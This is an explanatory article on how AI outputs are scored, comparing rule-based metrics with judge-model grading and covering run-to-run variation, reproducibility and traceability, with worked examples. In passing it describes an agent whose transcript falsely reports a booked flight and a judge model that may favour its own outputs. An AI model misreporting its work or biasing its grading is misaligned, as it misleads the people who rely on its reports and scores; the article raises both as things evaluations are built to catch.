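# Deterministic metrics, judge models and trust in AI evaluation scores

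## Two ways of scoring AI output, and who relies on the scores

AI evaluation means giving AI systems tasks and scoring what they produce. Most systems now being tested are large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to text, or agents, which are LLMs with access to tools such as a web browser, a database or a code editor. An evaluation is often a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks plus a way of turning each answer into a number.

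The score can come from a program that applies fixed rules, such as checking whether an answer matches the key or whether code passes its tests. It can also come from another language model that grades the answer. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", and the grading model is a judge model. The evaluator is the person or organisation that runs the evaluation or relies on its scores. Some papers also call the judge model an "evaluator", which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a score.

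### Deterministic metrics

A metric is a procedure for turning an output into a number. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows from the social sciences a distinction between a scoring procedure and the scores it produces. A scoring procedure is deterministic if it always gives the same score to the same recorded input. An agent may still behave differently each time it attempts a task, but the score of any one recorded attempt stays the same.

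The simplest deterministic metric is exact match. A program compares the system's answer with a stored correct answer, either character by character or with some tolerance for spacing and format. This works for questions such as what a company's third-quarter revenue was, an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

For code, evaluators use unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and check the result. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public Python projects, works this way. A repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

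In a schema check, a program tests whether an output contains the fields listed in a schema and whether each value is of the specified type. The program can reject an invoice that has no date or has a word where the total should be, but it doesn't check whether the total is correct.

Other metrics compare records. Anthropic separates an agent's transcript, the full record of what it wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An agent asked to book a flight may end its transcript with a message that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. A program that queries the database will catch this.

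Comparing graphs takes slightly more arithmetic. Suppose a system has to extract which companies own which from a set of documents, and the reference graph has ten ownership links. The system returns eight links, six of them correct, so its precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and its recall is 6/10 = 0.60. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. Anyone who has both graphs can identify the two false links and the four missing ones.

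Finally, a program can apply rules to the log of an agent's actions. In one of Anthropic's illustrations, a customer-support agent handles a refund, and the log must show an identity check, a refund of no more than 100 and a confirmation message, all within ten turns of conversation.

### What a judge model does

To use a judge model, an evaluator first writes a prompt template, which is a set of instructions with gaps. A program fills the gaps with the task, the output to be scored, and any reference answer or rubric (a written list of criteria, often with points). The judge model generates a reply, and the program extracts the verdict, which is the score or preference for that item. The reply may also contain a rationale, which is the model's stated reasons for the verdict.

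Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compress this into a formula:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the item to evaluate, C is the context (usually the prompt template), and ⊕ is whatever operation joins them. P is the probability function of the language model, which generates its reply piece by piece, and E is the resulting evaluation. P distinguishes a judge model from a metric such as exact match, which computes its result from a written rule. A judge model's verdict depends on its training as well as the prompt, so the prompt alone does not determine how much any phrase in the answer will count.

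*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a task that suits a judge model. Two chatbots received a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, which a program can grade by comparing letters. The follow-up question asked for three examples of how this affects the user's daily life, so there was no answer letter to compare. One chatbot repeated variations on "increasing the money supply", while the other wrote short paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the second answer and described the first as repetitive and short on clear examples.

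In a pairwise comparison, the judge model receives two answers and returns a preference, or a tie if the evaluator allows one. In single-answer scoring, it receives one answer and returns a grade, say from 1 to 10. A preference doesn't show whether either answer is good, so Gu and colleagues describe a format with separate options for "both good" and "both bad". The number of pairs also grows quickly. Comparing ten systems with one another takes 45 pairings per question, and comparing twenty takes 190. Grading each answer alone avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between answers, and that absolute grades are likely to shift more than preferences when the evaluator switches to a different judge model.

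Single-answer scoring seems to be more common than pairwise comparison, at least in medicine. Of the 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 42 scored one output at a time and 7 compared pairs.

The rationale is optional in either format. In one template that Gu and colleagues reproduce, the model must choose the better of two summaries but need not explain its choice. When there is a rationale, people tend to treat it as a selling point. Zheng and colleagues listed scalability and explainability as the two main benefits of judge models, citing explainability because the model supplies an explanation with its score. It is harder to establish whether such explanations show why the model reached its verdict.

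### Why judge models spread after 2023

Before judge models, evaluators had no good way to score open-ended text. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE are fast and consistent, but they score a translation or summary by how much of its wording it shares with a human-written reference. A good answer to "how does this affect my daily life?" can take thousands of forms, and most of them share few words with any particular reference. The best automatic tools for recognising that two differently worded answers mean the same thing are themselves language models, so evaluators were bound to have some interest in using them as graders.

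The alternative was human evaluation, which Zheng and colleagues considered the gold standard for measuring preferences but also "exceptionally slow and costly". RAND, the US research institute, describes the same constraint when graders must be scientific experts.

By early 2023, several groups were trying out language models as graders. Zheng and colleagues then conducted what they described as the first systematic study of the method. They wrote 80 open-ended questions, collected about 3,000 votes from experts and 30,000 from the public, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result did much to make the method respectable, though the study also documented several biases in the judge models.

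Researchers adopted judge models quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* Judge models appeared in fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the six years of the study. Automatic metrics stayed at around 95% throughout, so researchers have mostly added judge models to their metrics rather than replacing them. The sample excludes tasks where running the output shows whether it is correct, such as writing code, and judge models are least useful for those tasks.

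Official guidance now treats judge models as a normal tool for some tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science represents nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) suggests using judge models with detailed rubrics for items whose answers a program cannot verify. It also advises evaluators to consider how complex the outputs are when choosing between a non-deterministic grader and a rule-based one.

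Many evaluations use both rules and judge models. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical agents on patient records, uses rules for whatever a program can look up in the agent's log or the policy documents, and a judge model for questions such as whether the evidence supports a claim. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work alongside people, computes its checks on protected actions from execution logs and uses a judge model to assess the quality of the agent's clarifying questions. When an evaluation combines the two methods, it helps to know which parts of the final score come from each.

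### Who relies on a score

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critical study of AI benchmarks, distinguishes four uses of evaluation. Engineers use it to analyse errors during development, decision-makers to select a model, operators and regulators to judge whether a system is ready for deployment, and researchers to learn what a model can do in general. All of these groups may rely on the same score, even though they need it for different purposes.

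For a developer looking for a fault, a drop from 81 to 76 on a hundred tests is almost useless by itself, but a list of the tests that newly fail shows where to start. Developers are also in the best position to investigate. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explains that model providers have user data and internal test results as well as the public scores.

A team whose system receives a low score needs to be able to contest it. Anthropic mentions a flaw found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of end-to-end technical tasks. If a task tells the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look in one particular place, a competent agent can fail because it saved the script somewhere else. The team can then point to the line in the test that checks the location. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out long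 research tasks, splits each answer into cells and scores every cell by rule, partly so that people can cross-check disputed results.

Outsiders comparing systems have much less information. They include business decision-makers and procurement specialists, two groups that *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, lists among the users of evaluation reports. Dave and colleagues compare a model's capabilities to what economists call a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot directly assess, which is why buyers rely so heavily on published scores. Outsiders need to know that every system faced the same procedure and who had a stake in the result. Organisations that run evaluations sometimes take money from the companies they evaluate. A judge model can raise a similar worry. In CliniCARE-Bench, GPT-5.5 is both the judge and one of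 the systems under test. The study examines that dependence openly, but a buyer who sees only the ranking would have no reason to suspect it.

The officials who decide whether to release a model also rely on scores. They may work inside the company, since the leading developers have tied their own deployment decisions to capability thresholds, or they may be regulators. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols. Dave and colleagues note that regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and act on public scores, incident reports and press coverage. These officials most need validity, the assurance that a score measures what people take it to measure, because an itemised account of the points is little help if the test measured the wrong thing.

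### Trust and trustworthiness

An official trusts a score when she relies on it, for instance by approving a release because of it. A score, or the procedure behind it, is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. People can trust a broken test because its leaderboard is polished, or ignore a sound one because its report is unreadable. So people's confidence in a score is not evidence that the score is good. Evaluators should want warranted trust, which is reliance backed by good reasons.

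*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats metrics as a way for developers, engineers, regulators and users to learn how trustworthy an AI system is. But those people then have to rely on the metric, so they also need to know whether it is trustworthy. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) addresses this question for a scoring method built on judge models, which it calls "only as trustworthy as our reasons to believe it". The reasons it gives include that unrelated families of judge models agree and that the method recovers a known ordering of older and newer systems. A reader could not learn either of these from a single verdict, even one with a long rationale.

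Some researchers think deterministic scores provide better grounds for trust. DeepWeb-Bench's designers rejected a single grade from a judge model because such grades can vary noticeably between judge models, which they saw as conflicting with auditable evaluation. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) goes further for safety-critical uses and asks for traceable evidence and proof of deterministic calculation. The general argument behind these positions is that anyone with the rules and the recorded output can recompute a deterministic score and see where each point was won or lost. A judge model's verdict can't be verified this way, even with a rationale attached, so trust in it has to come from rubrics, human audits and requirements that others be able to reproduce the result.

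## Determinism and reproducibility: whether the same answer gets the same score

One argument for deterministic scores is that anyone can recompute them. Rerunning a program on one's own computer is a different check from trying to reproduce someone else's published result, and neither shows whether the score was right.

### Deterministic, repeatable, reproducible and correct

Determinism is a property of the scoring procedure. If exact match marks "Paris" correct today, it will do the same tomorrow and on any computer, and a programmer can confirm this by reading the code.

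A run is repeatable if the evaluator gets the same result when it does the same thing again. Repeatability in past runs doesn't guarantee the same result in future ones. Suppose a judge model compares two answers ten times and prefers the first answer every time. The verdict was repeatable over those ten runs, but the eleventh could go the other way. A judge model that preferred the second answer a fifth of the time would still give ten identical verdicts in about one in ten sets of ten runs.

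A result is reproducible if other people can obtain it from what the evaluator published. A company that scores its model by exact match on a secret set of questions gets a deterministic score, but no outsider can reproduce it. Outsiders may be able to reproduce a judge model's average over thousands of verdicts to within a point, even though many individual verdicts change.

A reproducible score can still be wrong. An answer key that contains a mistake will mark the right answer wrong every time. Judge models have a similar problem, which Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call "fixed randomness". Their example is a judge model that assesses a tumour-detection system and happens to miss a serious weakness. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, would make the judge model miss the weakness on every rerun.

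### A deterministic scorer that gives no reasons

A score can be deterministic without being transparent, and OmniScore is an example. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a family of small trained models that rate a text from 1 to 5 on informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness to the source.

OmniScore doesn't write anything. Its main part is an encoder, a neural network that reads a text and turns it into a list of numbers. Four small output layers then each reduce that list to a single number x, and a formula converts x into a score:

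S = 1 + 4σ(x)

The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, so S always lies between 1 and 5. The weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, stay fixed after training, and nothing in the calculation is random, so the same text gets the same four scores.

But the user receives only those four numbers. If a text gets 2.3 for clarity, OmniScore doesn't identify the unclear sentence. Someone with the weights could recompute every multiplication and still not find a rule such as "one point off for an undefined term". A score is traceable when it can be broken down into such rules, and determinism doesn't make that possible.

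Determinism does not make the scores right. Alam and colleagues trained OmniScore, a smaller and much cheaper model, to imitate GPT-4.1's scores on about 564,000 examples in 107 languages. They acknowledge that OmniScore probably inherits GPT-4.1's stylistic preferences and systematic errors.

They then compared it with human ratings of 8,617 texts. The best version was off by 0.78 points on average and came within one point of the human rating 74% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompted to act as a judge, was off by 1.01 points on average. The small model did better, but its average error was still larger than the gap between the average human rating, 4.33, and a perfect score.

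GPT-4.1 gave the training summaries an average of 1.62 for informativeness, while people gave the test summaries 4.24, although both sets came from the same collection of BBC articles. Alam and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how they built and rated the two sets. But OmniScore also made its largest errors (1.09 points) on summaries, the only task on which Gemini beat it. This is what one would expect if OmniScore had learned to score harshly from GPT-4.1.

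### Why a judge model varies at temperature zero

A judge model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how the software picks one. At temperature 1, the software draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), which in theory makes the judge model deterministic.

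Commercial services don't promise reproducible outputs. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. It also describes a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies.

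Rounding is the main reason a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model does a very large number of these sums. The rounding differences are tiny and usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the software picks.

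Parallel processing may not be why the order changes between runs. Graphics processors (GPUs) do many calculations at once, and a common explanation is that these finish in an unpredictable order. But in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times produced the same result each time, down to the last bit.

Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the batch size varies with how busy the server is. According to the same post, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), this varying load is the primary reason nearly all such services are nondeterministic, whether they run on GPUs or other chips. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the software splits long sums into blocks differently for different batch sizes, which changes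 the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Other users' requests that arrive at the same time can therefore change a judge model's verdict.

Evaluators who run a judge model on their own machines can also get different scores for the same answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can significantly change a model's replies. Models that reason at length before answering are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference that changes one early token can change the rest of the reasoning. This can affect a judge model that writes a rationale before its verdict. OmniScore is much less sensitive because it computes its scores in one pass, without generating text that a rounding difference could alter.

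Rounding may not be the only cause. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. On some systems the routing depends on which other requests are in the batch. Providers also spread traffic over different generations of hardware, and they can change the serving software without changing the model's name. Users see none of these differences, and when a provider releases a new version, an evaluator who calls the model by a general name may switch to it without noticing.

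### Ten runs of four judge models

Evaluators often pin a judge model (fix its version), set its temperature to 0, and then treat its verdicts as repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured how much verdicts still vary after both precautions.

Ayyagari stored one answer from each of ten models to every prompt in three benchmarks, so any later change in the scores had to come from the judging. For Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge model compared each answer with a fixed baseline answer and chose one or declared a tie. For MT-Bench, it graded each answer from 1 to 10. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, and three Claude models, all running on Google's cloud platform. Each judged the answers ten times.

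Ten runs make 45 pairs of runs. Ayyagari defines an item's flip rate as the share of those pairs in which the two verdicts differ. If nine runs favour one answer and one run favours the other, the flip rate is 9/45, or 20%. A 7–3 split gives 21/45, or about 47%. Averaging over all items gives the rates in this table:

| Judge model | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Average grade, MT-Bench |
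|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 7.64 |

Gemini's verdict was unstable on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, meaning it changed at least once across runs. On those comparisons, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. Multiplying 0.125 by 0.396 gives Gemini's 4.94%, which is the rate at which two runs disagreed across all the comparisons.

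That figure of roughly 40% is not very informative about any particular judge model, because it was between 34% and 40% for all four, including Haiku, whose verdicts almost never changed. Ayyagari shows that if the splits on the unstable items were spread evenly between 1–9 and 9–1, the average would be 11/27, or 40.7%. The judge models differ much more in how many comparisons they are unstable on than in how unstable they are on those comparisons.

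The comparison between them calls for caution. The platform may sometimes have returned a stored reply instead of running the model again, which would make all the measured flip rates too low and could account for some of Haiku's steadiness. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed, and a larger one might have made it more stable or less. Ayyagari also did not isolate the causes of the flips, since the platform's users can't see how it batches or routes requests. The basic finding still holds, because a deterministic judge would have had a flip rate of exactly zero.

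The rankings were much steadier than the verdicts. With Gemini as judge, the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Errors in individual verdicts largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts. Further down, some neighbours swapped places, as Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B did in four of the ten runs on AlpacaEval 2. The other judge models were less consistent. On Arena-Hard, the set of models in Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. Even Haiku's top five changed often, because two models were almost tied for fifth place.

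Ayyagari also asked how much a deterministic judge would help. A benchmark contains only a sample of the possible prompts, and a different sample could have reversed the order of two closely ranked models. Ayyagari simulated this by repeatedly resampling the prompts, then counted the pairs of neighbouring models that kept their order less than 95% of the time. With Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, six of the nine pairs did so, and there were still six after all of Gemini's run-to-run variation was removed from the simulation. Adding prompts would therefore help more than a deterministic judge in determining which of two similar models is better.

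Averaging over prompts doesn't help a developer who wants to know why one particular answer lost, though, because the individual verdict matters to them.

Ayyagari proposes that anyone who publishes a leaderboard should run the judge model at least five times, publish the scores from every run, and report how often verdicts changed. Models ranked next to each other should count as tied if the data cannot separate them. Five runs is a low minimum, because an answer that wins none of its five comparisons could still have a true chance of winning as high as about 45%. The extra runs cost a negligible amount compared with training a model, but they are a burden for a team that tests new prompts all day.

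### Harder comparisons and more runs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with more closely matched answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still varied on 7 of the 29 questions, and on one of them it gave its most common verdict in only half of the runs.

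Yagubyan counts the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict, so a 9–1 split counts as 10%. Ayyagari's measure would count the same split as 20%, so Yagubyan's rates would be even higher on that measure. But Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, which raises the rate on either measure.

The cause of the flips at temperature 0 is also uncertain. Yagubyan attributes them to technical factors such as batching and rounding. But the order of the two answers varied at random between runs in the main experiment, and Yagubyan describes the temperature-0 test as a repeat of the same comparison. If the order varied there too, some of the flips may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first, which GPT-4o-mini showed in the main experiment.

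Yagubyan also calculated how many runs a dependable majority verdict needs, using the majority of all 50 runs at temperature 1 as the reference. A single run matched the reference 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% took 11 runs on average, and 50 were not enough for the most contested questions. Giving every comparison the same number of runs therefore seems wasteful. An evaluator could start with a few runs for each comparison and use the rest on those that turn out to be close.

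### Replacing the judge

Changing the judge model causes more variation than rerunning the same one. Yagubyan's two judge models came from the same company, but their majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions (76%). This is about halfway between the agreement expected by chance and perfect agreement.

Ayyagari's judge models gave the same stored answers average MT-Bench grades ranging from 7.64 to 9.58, so an MT-Bench grade means little without the name of the judge. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ranked about 8 of the 45 possible pairs of models in opposite orders, and Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 did so for about 13. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on only about one pair. The disagreement on Arena-Hard may be inflated, because a length limit cut off roughly 13% of the answers and judge models may differ in how they treat an unfinished answer.

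Ayyagari then listed 15 orderings one would expect, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in every run with Gemini as judge, but only eight held in every run with every judge. In one case, Gemini was the only judge that ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above a rival from Alibaba on Arena-Hard. Gemini may favour its own output, though the unfinished answers could also explain the result. Ten identical runs with Gemini alone would not have revealed a problem.

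Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether upgrading a judge model makes its verdicts more accurate. They compared verdicts with existing labels in four datasets, using a series of Qwen3 models of increasing size and a series of successive MiniMax releases. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, but later gains were smaller and less regular. No step from one MiniMax release to the next made a statistically significant difference, and no judge model was the most accurate on every dataset.

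When a score rises after a change of judge model, the system under test may be no better. The new judge may be more accurate, have different biases, or be better suited to the type of question. An evaluator can tell whether the change of judge raised the score only by running both judges on the same stored answers, which requires keeping those answers and access to the old judge.

### Whether determinism costs accuracy

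Evaluators may not want to make judge models as deterministic as possible, because the average of several randomly sampled grades can agree better with human grades than a single deterministic grade does. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o grade answers from 1 to 5, once with greedy decoding and five times with random sampling. The greedy grades had a correlation of 0.635 with human grades, while the mean of the five sampled grades had a correlation of 0.666. With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as judge, the figures were 0.593 and 0.641.

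This is probably because greedy decoding discards information. If a judge model gives 4 and 5 similar probabilities, greedy decoding returns the same whole number every time, while an average of several samples can be 4.4 or 4.6. The other results fit this explanation. Taking the most common of GPT-4o's five grades, which is also a whole number, gave a correlation of only 0.647. Most of the improvement therefore came from the finer scale rather than the extra runs themselves.

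Didenko and colleagues cite a related warning about measuring language models at temperature 0. In an example with true-or-false questions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. These numbers would follow if the model's chance of answering correctly were spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, it would get 2/3 of them right on average. At temperature 0, it always gives its more probable answer, so it would be right wherever its chance exceeds 1/2, which is the case for 3/4 of the questions. Temperature 0 can likewise turn a judge model's 55–45 preference into a unanimous one, so the evaluator can no longer tell that the comparison was close.

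This is a good objection to greedy decoding but a weaker one to determinism. An evaluator can publish five sampled grades, and anyone can recompute their mean. If the model's owner discloses the probabilities of the possible grades, a program can compute the average directly, without sampling. The objection doesn't apply to unit tests or exact match, which have no range of verdicts to average.

Averaging removes errors that vary from run to run, but a judge model tends to make the same mistakes each time. When Yang and colleagues took majority votes from the smallest Qwen3 model on LLMBar, adding votes made the answer more stable but only slightly more accurate. Accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The model's errors were almost perfectly correlated across runs.

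### What others need in order to reproduce a verdict

A judge model can give the same answer different scores, so evaluators have to do extra work to make its results reproducible. This work is one of the external mechanisms that are supposed to support trust in the model's verdicts.

The prompt template is the first thing to publish, because its wording can change the verdict even when the judge model stays the same. Yagubyan wrote two prompts that asked for the same comparison in different words and tried them on ten questions with both judge models. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases.

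Raw replies also matter, because the program that extracts verdicts from them can fail. In an early trial by Ayyagari, about 24% of Gemini's replies contained no readable verdict, mostly because the model repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Requiring a fixed reply format nearly eliminated these failures.

Yang and colleagues describe a worse case from their own work. They had pairs of judge models debate their verdicts, and debate appeared to raise one pair's accuracy by almost 32 percentage points. But whenever the program couldn't parse a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. It didn't save the raw replies or log the failures, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate. They recommend publishing the raw outputs, the share of replies the program could parse, and the rule for handling the rest.

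A prompt is of little use if the judge model is no longer available. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but Google's platform withdrew the older one during the study. Publishing an exact version name doesn't protect against this, but using a judge model with open weights does, since anyone can keep a copy and run it for as long as they have suitable hardware. However, the evaluator may have to give up a more accurate closed model.

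Open weights also let the evaluator control the serving software and so remove the batch effect. Batch-invariant inference does this by splitting the sums in the same way however many requests arrive together. SGLang, the serving software that LMSYS describes, now includes it. When Thinking Machines used batch-invariant inference in the test that had earlier produced 80 different replies, all 1,000 runs gave the same reply. Didenko and colleagues report that batch invariance lowers throughput by roughly a third, and note that commercial services do not guarantee it. That slowdown seems acceptable for a judge model that grades a few thousand answers. Scores can still change if the judge is replaced or the prompt is reworded.

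Published logs can also be false. An evaluator could claim that the author of each answer was hidden from the judge model when it wasn't. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose a commit-and-reveal scheme to prevent this. A program combines the judge's score with a secret random string and turns them into a hash, a short code from which nobody can work out the original. The hash goes onto a public blockchain before the answer's author is revealed. The judge's operator then publishes the score and the secret string, so that anyone can recompute the hash and check that the score hasn't changed. Without the random string, an outsider could hash each of the few possible scores and see which matched.

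Their evidence that judge models need this is thin. In a pilot with 58 questions, they report that some judges gave higher scores once the author's identity was revealed. One of their strongest results, an increase of 1.56 points, comes from only nine questions, and they tested so many combinations of judge and author that a few should look significant by chance. Their formula also subtracts the revealed score from the anonymous one, so a positive gap should mean that the score fell after the reveal, yet they interpret positive gaps as increases. The scheme doesn't depend on these results, but it can prove only that a score existed before the reveal. The operator could still have run the judge model more than once, and the judge could have recognised the author's style.

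Official bodies have begun to ask for some of these things but do not yet require them. NIST's announcement *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The agency invited comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, until the end of March 2026. The practices in the draft are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. A companion NIST document, AI 800-3, presents a statistical method for quantifying the uncertainty in a benchmark score and demonstrates it on 22 models and three benchmarks.

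The best-practice document from the international network of government evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover tests of agents and refers readers to other guidance, including the NIST guide. Tests of agents require recording more details, such as the software that connects the model to its tools and the configuration of its environment. Another team needs these details to obtain comparable results, even if a deterministic program computes the final score.

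### Deterministic metrics have settings too

Deterministic metrics, like judge models, need such requirements. BLEU, the word-overlap metric, is deterministic, yet for years researchers published BLEU scores that nobody could compare. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Matt Post traced the problem to differences between programs in how they split text into words, whether they ignored capital letters, and how they handled missing matches.

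The same answer can get different scores depending on how a program splits the text. Suppose the reference is "It is cold today." and the system wrote "It's cold today." A program that splits only at spaces finds three words in the system's sentence, two of which appear in the reference, so the precision is 2/3, or 0.67. A program that also separates punctuation and contractions finds five units: "It", "'s", "cold", "today" and the full stop. Four of them appear in the reference, so the precision is 4/5, or 0.80.

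BLEU takes the geometric mean of such precisions for single words and for runs of two, three and four words. If no run of four words matches, one of the precisions is zero, so the whole score is zero. Some programs avoid this by replacing the zero with a small positive number, which is called smoothing, but they don't all use the same number. Two papers could therefore report different BLEU scores for the same translation even if neither contains an error.

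The remedy is to publish the settings and check the program. Lucas and colleagues checked their own evaluation tool by comparing its BLEU, ROUGE and other deterministic metrics with those of established software libraries. The scores matched to within 0.00001, so people who use the tool and the library in the same way will get the same number. This check doesn't help anyone interpret an old paper that omitted its settings.

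Anyone with the program, settings and texts behind a BLEU score can reproduce it. Publishing the same information isn't enough for a judge model on a commercial service, because the provider controls the hardware, the batches and how long the model stays available. An open judge model with batch-invariant inference is almost as reproducible as BLEU, and so is OmniScore. But a developer who recomputes a BLEU score can also list which words matched and which didn't. If she recomputes an OmniScore clarity score of 2.3, she gets 2.3 again and still doesn't know what was unclear. The open judge model would give her the same rationale word for word, but that isn't evidence that the rationale describes how the model reached its verdict.

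## Traceability: what it means for a score to have visible causes

To see where an output won or lost points, a developer needs a traceable score. A score is traceable if it passes three tests:

1. The score is a stated function of named checks.
2. Anyone who has the record can redo each check by hand.
3. Changing one feature of the output changes the score by an amount that a person can predict.

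OmniScore fails the first test because its formula works on numerical weights instead of named checks. A judge model's verdict fails for the same reason. But some evaluators turn rubrics into checks that a program can run, and those scores can pass.

A score can have a public formula and still be hard to predict. *Matter to Mechanism* (Sourav, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark on which AI systems propose solutions to problems in materials science, mostly about batteries. Its novelty score depends on how closely a proposal's wording resembles that of the five most similar proposals in the collection. A program can compute this quickly, but nobody could predict how much changing one word would move the score. Another part of the benchmark counts causal connectives such as "thereby" and "leading to", adding 0.25 for each different one, up to a maximum of 1. This is a crude way to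 look for causal reasoning, but anyone can predict how adding "thereby" will change the score.

Researchers also use "traceable" in a weaker sense. *One-Eval* (2026) describes a system that records which benchmarks it ran, with which settings, and what happened on each item. Outsiders can use this record to verify what the evaluator did, but the score may still be a judge model's unexplained 7 out of 10. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, recommends that outsiders be able to verify a scoring decision independently of the judge's reasoning, which is closer to the three tests.

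### A graph comparison worked by hand

Suppose a system reads a report on an accident at a water plant and has to list the facts in it as a graph. Each fact links two things by a relation, such as "valve – failed on – 4 March". The reference graph holds ten facts. The system's output has nine, and seven of them match. The other facts are these:

| In the reference but missing from the output | In the output but not in the reference |
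|---|---|
| leak – caused – shutdown | storm – caused – shutdown |
| pump – installed in – 2019 | pump – installed in – 2016 |
| inspector – reported – crack | |

Precision is 7/9, or 0.778, and recall is 7/10, or 0.70. Their harmonic mean, F1, simplifies to twice the number of matches divided by the total number of facts in both graphs. Here that is 14/19, or 0.737.

Now suppose the system had named the right cause of the shutdown. One unsupported fact becomes one of the missing ones, so there are eight matches and F1 rises to 16/19, or 0.842. The developer can work out the effect of other changes in the same way:

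| Change to the output | Matches | Facts in output | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 9 | 0.737 |
| Replace "storm" with "leak" as the cause | 8 | 9 | 0.842 |
| Delete the claim about the storm | 7 | 8 | 0.778 |
| Add the inspector's report | 8 | 10 | 0.800 |
| Add another unsupported fact | 7 | 10 | 0.700 |

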